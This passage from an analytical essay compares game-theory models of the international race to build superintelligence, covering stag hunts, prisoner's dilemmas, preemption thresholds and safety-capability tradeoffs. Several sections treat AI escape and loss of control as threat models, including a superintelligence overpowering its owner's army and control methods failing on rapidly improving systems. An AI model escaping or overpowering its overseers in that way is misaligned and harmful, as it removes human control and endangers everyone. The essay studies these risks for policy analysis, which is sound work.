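| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At 5 percent, a side that trusts its rival to pause can still gain 5 by building. At 20 percent, it would lose 10, so a believable promise from its rival to pause is enough to keep it from building. The shared harm has the same effect in the game of building bombs.

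In both columns, building is the best reply to a rival that builds. The rival has already created the danger, so a second builder doesn't add to it and gains an even chance of the prize. The advantage of joining is (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. A government that is sure its rival will build should therefore build too, even if it thinks the project will probably end in disaster.

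The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival. If the rival pauses, a side can't lose to it, so the payoff for losing doesn't affect the choice between pausing too and building alone. Replacing −*W* with −1,000 for the loser would leave *q\** at 10 percent. Fear of a rival's victory, the usual reason people give for racing, therefore can't by itself turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

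### How much trust a pause needs

Fear of losing can still start a race, because the worse losing would be, the surer each side must be that the other will pause. In the 20 percent column, building instead of pausing lowers a side's payoff by 10 if the rival pauses (−10 instead of 0) and raises it by 8 if the rival builds (−18 instead of −26). If *p* is the chance that the rival will build, pausing is better when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p*, or when *p* is below five ninths. If losing to the rival were as bad as losing control, at −90, building would raise the payoff by 40 when the rival builds, and pausing would be better only if *p* were below one fifth.

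The margin is even smaller when the risk of disaster is just above the threshold. At 11 percent, with the original payoffs, a side that builds instead of pausing is only 1 worse off if its rival pauses and 8.9 better off if its rival builds. It would have to be about 90 percent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. The game is a stag hunt at both 11 percent and 20 percent, but an agreement would need far better monitoring to hold at 11 percent.

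This weakens the optimistic conclusion of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, and infers that by their estimates an agreement with China is possible in principle. But if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, an estimate of 10 percent would put them, and Shah, right at the threshold. The post also considers a disaster 99 times as bad, which would lower the threshold to 1 percent and leave much more room for an agreement.

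The ratio could also be lower. One reader of the post pointed out that a fast route to superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who hoped for that might think winning was as good as losing control was bad, which would make the threshold 50 percent.

Other changes to the assumptions produce different games. If one side is ahead and has a 75 percent chance of finishing first, and the risk of disaster is 5 percent, its average payoff is 0.25 when both build and 0 when both pause. The leader does slightly better when both build, so it is in a deadlock and has no reason to want an agreement. Its rival averages −9.25 when both build and badly wants one.

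The assumption that a second builder adds no danger matters even more. Suppose instead that both sides finish their systems, each system has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping, and the first to finish still gets the prize if neither escapes. The chance that at least one escapes is 36 percent, so each side gets −32.4 if both build. A side that pauses alone still gets −26, so pausing is now the best reply to building, and the game is harmony. This version is harmony whenever the risk from each system is above *W*/*D*, or about 11 percent.

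If the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, the second builder is just competing for the prize. If it can't, each additional superintelligence may add to the danger. The range of risks that produces a stag hunt then almost disappears, and a state that takes the danger seriously should hold back even if its rival doesn't. This possibility comes up only in the discussion under the post. The post also treats *q* as fixed, whereas other models let racers choose how much safety to give up.

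### If someone will build it anyway

In the forum model, both sides can pause, in which case superintelligence never arrives. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The countries choose only how fast to develop it. "Baseline" development includes normal efforts to reduce risk, while "accelerated" development shifts resources away from those efforts.

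The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology. If both go at the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

Accelerating while the other country stays at baseline raises the chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain of 0.5 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

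(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

Abraham and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.3 × 60, or 18.

| One country's payoff | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone | 78 | 68 |
| Both at baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |
| Baseline alone | 42 | 32 |
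| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

As in the forum model, if one country accelerates, the other's best reply is to accelerate too, because the first has already put both in danger and the second adds nothing to that danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

Making defeat worse can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model, but not in the forum model. For example, if *B* falls from 40 to 10, the left side of the RAND condition rises to 27, and a shared cost of 20 no longer makes the game a stag hunt. This can happen because AGI always arrives in the RAND model. Even if both countries hold back, one wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to improve its odds. If the two sides fear each other's victory more than anything else, an agreement to go slowly is therefore harder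 to keep than an agreement to stop.

### When the race takes many rounds

Countries can change their speed as the race goes on. In the second part of the RAND report, they choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they gain something from ordinary AI progress along the way. The prospect of future rounds can keep rivals cooperating, but in this model AGI could arrive in any round and end the game.

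Suppose each country must pick one speed and keep to it, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, so the countries collect nine rounds of earnings on average before it arrives. With a shared cost of 20, accelerating alone leaves a country 2 worse off once AGI arrives. But if accelerating also earns an extra 0.25 per round, the country gains 2.25 over nine rounds, for a net gain of 0.25. So even small profits before AGI can make accelerating the best reply to a rival's restraint, although the danger from AGI is large enough to make the one-shot game a stag hunt.

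Repetition can also help. Suppose both countries agree to stay at baseline, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Take the case with a shared cost of 10, which was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, and leave out the earnings along the way. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start of one round. AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, so the head start is worth a tenth of 18, or 1.8. But breaking the agreement also makes the shared cost of 10 certain, because both countries will then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the country loses more than it gains.

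Cheating on the agreement would be worthwhile if AGI had more than about a 56 percent chance (10/18) of arriving before the other country could respond. An agreement can therefore survive a prisoner's dilemma, as long as cheating is slow to succeed and quick to detect. But the same agreement might hold for years and then collapse when both sides believe they are about to reach AGI.

In the later RAND paper that starts from a prisoner's dilemma, Root is less hopeful about repetition. In the opening game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only the growing danger of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation creates conditions for cooperation. Repetition doesn't automatically bring restraint,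 because more rounds give each side more chances to attack as well as to punish cheating.

### The laggard's gamble

The two countries in the basic forum and RAND models are evenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one to be ahead. Each country either races, with a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it wins, or pauses to make the system completely safe, which slows it down. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

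Depending on this cost and the size of the lead, they find four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Their formulas give thresholds for the case in which the winner gets everything and luck plays only a small part. If the two states are level, they race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

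Now suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and losing control has a payoff of −2. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing instead of pausing. Even after subtracting the risk of disaster, its average payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The leader should still pause even if it expects the laggard to race. It gets 0.57 by pausing, because it will probably still win and will do so safely, compared with 0.47 by racing. The laggard pauses too only if the payoff from losing control falls below about −3.7.

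The laggard in this example would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused, so the race doesn't result from confusion or mistrust, and assurances from the leader wouldn't prevent it. In the naval race, being behind weakened Germany's case for building, because Britain could keep its lead. Here the state that is behind has the stronger reason to gamble, since it has little to lose by rushing and the leader's caution gives it a chance to get ahead.

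Two changes make a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the level at which evenly matched states can agree to pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the role of luck lowers that level by about the same amount, because cutting corners then does less to improve the odds of winning. This second change makes the winner less predictable. Roussel and colleagues describe it as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

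The equations also make a pause look more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because a state that pauses can still win. If the two states are level and only one races, the one that pauses has about an 18 percent chance of building a safe superintelligence first. So pausing can be the best reply to racing in this model, and a fairly small loss from disaster is enough to make an agreement possible. In the forum model, where a pause means giving up the prize, a 15 percent risk of disaster would make the game a stag hunt only if disaster were more than 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. For a moratorium in which nobody gets superintelligence, a threshold of 5.7 is probably more realistic than 1.6.

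*The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, compares the AI race with the Manhattan Project. Once the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, a bomb that worked as designed endangered only its target, whereas a superintelligence could be as intelligent as its designers wanted and still turn on them. The essay argues that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma are assuming, usually without saying so, that the expected benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing control.

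The same essay concedes that the major powers are still investing as if they believed this. As evidence that the belief is weakening, it cites open letters, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks an escaped AI would be several times as bad as a victory would be good, as the model requires.

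### The trust dilemma

Advocates of racing and advocates of a pause often start from different predictions about AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid this problem by assuming, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

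One danger of the race is war. If an American superintelligence could disable the nuclear forces of China and Russia, both countries would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the threat, couldn't detect the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals that didn't understand the threat wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to beat them. A project large enough to build a superintelligence would be very hard to hide. And if the rivals had a good chance of winning, the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

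Another risk is loss of control. To give its owner a decisive advantage, a system would have to surpass every army and every other AI before anyone else caught up. It would probably have to improve very quickly, perhaps because AI systems were speeding up AI research. Methods for controlling one version might then fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find new methods. If control failed, a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army.

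The last danger is that, if the AI can be controlled, whoever runs the project could use it to stage a coup. They would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and a coup could destroy the democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect. A race would make a coup more likely because the work would have to be fast and secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work, since neither side wants to cheat.

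Their case is strong on war and loss of control, where a builder can't shift the harm it suffers onto someone else. It is weaker on concentrated power. A coup would be terrible for most citizens but could be very good for the people who carried it out, who might also be the ones deciding whether to race. The Soviet anthrax program continued after the deaths at Sverdlovsk partly because its harms fell on people who had no say in the program.

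How reliable verification must be depends on the payoffs, and two examples in the paper support different answers. One is a payoff table in which two entries appear to have been swapped, because as printed they make restraint the best reply even to racing. With those entries corrected, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. A state should then hold back unless it thinks its rival has more than an eight-in-nine chance of racing, so very rough verification would be enough.

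In the other example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as losing control of its own. Building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent chance, so the United States builds. Holding back would become the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of China cheating below 10 percent.

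Katzke and Futerman would answer that 10 percent understates the danger, because it leaves out war and the collapse of democracy. If racing had a 50 percent chance of ending in one of these disasters, the United States could accept almost a 50 percent chance of Chinese cheating. But this argument depends on how likely the disasters are rather than on the structure of the race, and they deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

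### The case that racing wins anyway

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue against Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* made the case for racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his response to the hope that governments will cooperate once they take the dangers seriously. He thinks governments that understood how dangerous superintelligence was would also understand how powerful it was, and would see that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind forever. In the forum model's terms, whatever convinces them that *D* is large will also convince them that *W* is large. He adds that climate treaties have struggled with what looks like a far easier problem.

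Hunter Ash makes a related argument that a state can fire back after a nuclear attack, but has no time to build a superintelligence once a rival has switched on a controlled one. Ash concludes that the math of deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". The forum post replies that 50% is the right threshold only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that the threat of mutual destruction does not deter states that consider losing their sovereignty even worse. Arthur Compton reportedly thought destruction was worse when he considered the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But even a state that fears subjugation more than destruction has no reason to race against a rival it is sure has stopped, unless it also wants the prize. Its fear makes it demand more proof that the rival has stopped, as in the example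 where the acceptable chance of cheating fell from five ninths to one fifth.

Much of the case for racing is about what a state should do if a rival builds advanced AI. The forum post, Abraham and colleagues, and Katzke and Futerman all accept that the best reply is to build it too. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether a state would still want to build if it were certain that nobody else would. It would if its expected gain from winning were larger than its expected loss from its own AI, and it would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, or perhaps a deadlock. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to break out would be too great, while Katzke and Futerman think the danger to the builder would outweigh the temptation.

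Ash also doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty. If he is right, two states in a stag hunt may race just as hard as two in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither can be sure that the other has stopped. What states want from an agreement would still depend on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, a state that has stopped building gains by proving it, so it should welcome its rival's inspectors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would like to inspect its rival while hiding its own work.

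## Does a larger possible catastrophe slow the racers down?

In the forum model, a large enough catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt, in which an agreement to pause is possible. By contrast, in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the size of a catastrophe that would strike everyone has no effect on when the racers deploy their systems once a race is under way.

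### A loss that cancels out

Tan's two players race to deploy AGI, which costs *I*. With probability *s* the AI is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the player who came second gets a share *f*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The average payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − *s*)*D*, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than

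*I* / ((1 − 2*f*)*s*)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if *V* were greater than

(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / ((1 − *f*)*s*)

This second threshold, the survival threshold, does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect deploying to leave them worse off.

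Suppose *I* is 1, the follower gets no share of the prize, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The payoffs below are for a prize worth 50.

| Size of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −26 | −50 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | −476 | −500 | 2 | 1,002 |

Leading is better by 24 in both rows, so making the catastrophe ten times as large doesn't change when the players deploy. It does widen the suicide region, and the players expect to lose much more from the same decision.

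The chance of catastrophe still matters, because a leader whose AI fails gets no prize. If the chance that the AI is safe falls from 50 to 10 percent, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 10. But the effect is weak, since with a prize worth 50, a player would hold back only if it thought the AI had less than a 2 percent chance of being safe.

In the suicide region, the players race because they think holding back would leave the danger exactly as large. This doesn't require the Lowy Institute essay's assumption that states fear defeat more than destruction. In Tan's equations, a follower whose rival deploys a safe AI gets 0, which is far better than −*D*.

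Tan's remedies follow from the cancellation. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe AI appears in only one payoff, so it doesn't cancel. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 102. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which all the harm is private in this way, so a developer that skips safety steps risks only its own gains. Tan calculates that such a penalty would have to be twice *D* to make a player as careful as someone who counted both players' losses, and concedes that nobody could post that much collateral. The players could also share the prize. If the follower got a quarter of it, the threshold would double to 4, and as the follower's share approached one half, the advantage of being first would disappear.

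### What a player gets by waiting

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that decides against a first strike keeps the peace, so waiting is worth 0. If *s* is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking is better than waiting only if *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*

This is the survival threshold for a race in which the loser gets nothing. With the same numbers, the threshold would be 102 or 1,002, so a larger catastrophe does deter a first strike. The only difference between the two cases is that a nuclear state that waits survives, while an AI developer that waits gets its rival's AI, which carries the same chance of catastrophe as its own would have.

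Tan therefore assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND ask whether countries should start to accelerate. If the rival is certain to deploy, the forum and RAND models lead to the same conclusion as Tan's, because in both the best reply to racing is to race, however bad the disaster would be.

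The result changes quickly if the rival might wait. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will deploy if you don't, and suppose that if both wait, nobody deploys and each gets 0. The expected loss from waiting is then *p*(1 − *s*)*D*, so part of the catastrophe term no longer cancels, and deploying becomes better once the value exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*.

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if the catastrophe is 100 | Threshold if it is 1,000 |
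|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |

Only the first row doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. With a prize worth 50 and a catastrophe of 100, a player should wait if it sees more than a 48 percent chance that its rival would wait too. If the catastrophe is 1,000, a 5 percent chance is enough. So a larger catastrophe can slow the racers down by reducing how much they need to trust each other, as long as they already have some trust.

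Tan accepts that if monitoring shows a rival is far from a working system, the leader can use the survival threshold instead of the preemption threshold. The pressure to rush would return as the rival got close.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that falls short of ruin, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the players' estimates of *D*. This seems too narrow, because a disaster would probably also lower their estimates of *s*, and it might persuade each player that the other was now willing to stop. In the table, the size of the catastrophe matters again even if the chance that the rival deploys falls only from 100 to 90 percent.

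### When each can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the rival's decision depend on what it sees. Two firms develop a technology step by step, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. Each step raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but carries some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. The risk comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built.

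A firm should take another step if its rival's technology stays the same and the percentage gain in its own profits is larger than the added chance of disaster. For example, a step that would permanently raise profits by 3 percent is worth a 2 percent risk of losing everything, but not a 4 percent risk. Firms keep going whatever their rivals do when the risk is low, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

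If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will also prefer to stop. Tan's comparison leaves out this response, so the follower's restraint has no effect on the leader.

This result depends on good information. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. They may also do so if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Somewhat faster monitoring can even make matters worse, because it gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused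 too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, but they are some evidence that a rival's deployment is not certain.

### Racing because the rival is more dangerous

The catastrophe also stops canceling if the two players' systems are not equally safe. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a chance *s*₁ of being safe and its rival's has a chance *s*₂. If the loser gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following becomes

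*s*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a player rates its own AI at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent, the premium is 10 when the catastrophe, *D*, is 100, and 100 when *D* is 1,000. When *D* is above 10, the premium exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The people most worried about catastrophe would then have the most reason to race, if they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

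Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Each may sincerely believe his own company is the safest, but at most one can be right. If they all act on this belief, most will be hurrying to replace a rival's AI with one that is no safer.

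The premium can also be negative. Tan's model assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that feels less pressure might deploy later and more safely. Suppose a player's AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe today, and holding back would give the rival time to reach 60 percent. The player should then deploy only if the prize is worth more than 22 when the catastrophe is 100, or more than 202 when it is 1,000. Under the same formula, a worried player has reason to race or to hold back depending on what it thinks its rival would do with the extra time.

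### How much safety to give up

Besides choosing whether to deploy or wait, real developers choose how much testing to do and how many precautions to take. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

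Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. These two effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

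or at full safety if this is more than 1. Teams take more care when capability varies widely, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. They take less care when there are more rivals or more enmity.

In the model, the size of the catastrophe affects safety through enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains enmity as a comparison between a disaster and a rival's victory. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a rival −10 and disaster −90. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing (20) divided by the gap between winning and disaster (100), or 0.2. Roughly doubling the size of the disaster, to −190, would lower enmity to 0.1. With two teams and *μ* at 0.2, this would raise safety from 50 percent to 100 percent, eliminating the risk of disaster.

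A later version of the model supports this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow states to differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They prove that when states consider a disaster worse on average, the race becomes safer or stays the same. They suggest that democracies may fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy would take fewer safety precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Concern about disaster therefore helps less when only one side feels it.

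These models differ from Tan's because each team's choice changes the probability of disaster. A more careful winner is less likely to ruin everyone, so a larger potential loss gives each team more reason to take care. In Tan's comparison the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, so a player doesn't become any safer by holding back. The same difference explains why pausing can be the best reply to racing in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses may still win.

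### Enmity, rivals and information

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the risk of disaster in three cases: when teams know no one's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows everyone's. A few examples using those formulas show how the conditions interact.

| Conditions | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
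| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. As another reason to worry about crowded races, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

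More surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to rush if it knows a rival is close behind. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But this ignorance is hard to maintain, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

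Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes, and call a race more "decisive" when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. Open information lets both states relax if they are far apart, but leads both to cut safety sharply if they are nearly level. In one of their simulations with high enmity, openness is safer until a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. In more decisive races, it is safer for states to know only their own capabilities.

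Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and the British had a much better idea of what was required, and spending rose steeply. South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. South Africa's neighbors, for instance, could not have built nuclear weapons regardless of what they knew.

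This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals need to see each other stop. A developer has a reason to stop if it knows a competitor has stopped, but it may have a reason to skip a month of testing if it knows the competitor is one month behind.

### When dropping out is better than winning

A team that knows everyone's capabilities can work out whether overtaking the leader is worth the extra danger. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To catch up, the second team must reduce its safety to *s* − *Δ*, so its average payoff from winning would be *s* − *Δ*. Its average payoff from letting the leader win is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

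With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the second team will overtake the leader if the leader chooses more than 40 percent safety. At 40 percent, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 20 percent to catch up, and its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it does so or lets the leader win. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting safety to catch up, but the leader has already given up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

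The second team could do better by leaving the race, if the leader believed its rival had left for good. With no challengers, the leader could build its AI with full precautions. The second team's payoff would then rise from 0.2 to 1 − *e*, or 0.5, and the leader's would rise from 0.4 to 1.

The case for dropping out is strongest in the most reckless races. Imagine two developers whose systems have a 99 percent and a 98 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the first dropped out and the second then took enough time to reduce its risk to 1 percent, the first would go from near-certain disaster to a 99 percent chance of living with a rival's safe AI. It should prefer this unless it considers the rival's victory almost as bad as the disaster. The argument is stronger when the possible disaster is larger, because a rival's victory is then less bad by comparison.

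But each developer would rather be the one that stays, so they are in something like a game of Chicken and may both hold out too long. The one that drops out must also convince its rival that it won't come back, since a leader that expected a challenger to return would keep cutting corners. The leader must then spend the extra time on safety. When enmity is total, the developer that drops out gains nothing even if all this goes well.

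### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually gain knowledge of a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster, the winner gets 0, and the loser gets −*e*. Any state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

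A state that has fallen behind has only a primitive version of the technology. In one example, deploying that version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, but if the state caught up, it could build something just as powerful with only a 1 percent chance. When enmity is high and the primitive version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys it despite the risk, so a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. The leader may then hurry, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, which is a version of Tan's saviour premium. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

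Some evidence suggests that people behave like these laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. It tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race, and found that falling behind pushed them toward unsafe choices. But the players did not face a real catastrophe, and the fear of one might restrain a government more.

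Making the technology safer can also increase the danger, because states become willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version always has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The states' choices depend on how dangerous the most powerful version is. When more than one outcome is stable, the table gives the safest.

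| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | State in the lead | State behind | Both, if they draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | deploys it | deploys it | deploy it |
| About 17–20% | deploys the weaker version | waits | deploy it |
| Above about 20% | waits | waits | deploy the weaker version |

Reducing the risk of each use of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would then use it at every stage of the race. A much larger reduction would bring the overall chance down again, because states that already deploy their most powerful version can't respond by taking further risks.

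Risk compensation can therefore make it harmful to share a modest safety improvement with a rival. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which major militaries have been reluctant to deploy without human supervision. A partial fix might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to deploy unsupervised, even though substantial risks remained. The concern is weaker between bitter enemies. They may be willing to use their most dangerous systems anyway, in which case even a small improvement makes a disaster less likely.

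## Does more capable AI leave its builder better or worse off?

A developer that already has a powerful model benefits from training a more capable one only if the added advantage outweighs the added risk.

Suppose a developer's lead over its rivals is worth 10 to it if it keeps control of its AI, losing control is worth −90, and the chance of losing control is 5 percent. The expected value of its position is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. A stronger model would raise the value of the lead to 12. If *q* is the chance of losing control of that model, the expected value becomes 12(1 − *q*) − 90*q*, or 12 − 102*q*. This equals 5 when *q* is about 6.9 percent, so building the stronger model leaves the developer better off only if it adds less than about 1.9 percentage points of risk.

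In general, if the current advantage is *W*, the loss is *D* and the current risk is *q*, a step that adds Δ*W* to the advantage pays only if it adds less risk than

(1 − *q*)Δ*W* / (*W* + Δ*W* + *D*)

| Change to the example | Most extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 points |
| The step raises the advantage only to 10.5 | 0.5 points |
| The step raises the advantage to 20 | 8.6 points |
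| Losing control costs 990 | 0.2 points |

These figures hold if the developer keeps its advantage of 10 when it stands still. If rivals would otherwise catch up and cut the advantage to 8, standing still is worth only 3.1, and the developer can accept about 3.7 extra points of risk to reach 12. Whether a more capable model leaves its developer better off therefore depends on how much advantage and danger the model adds and how quickly rivals catch up.

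### What a stronger model adds

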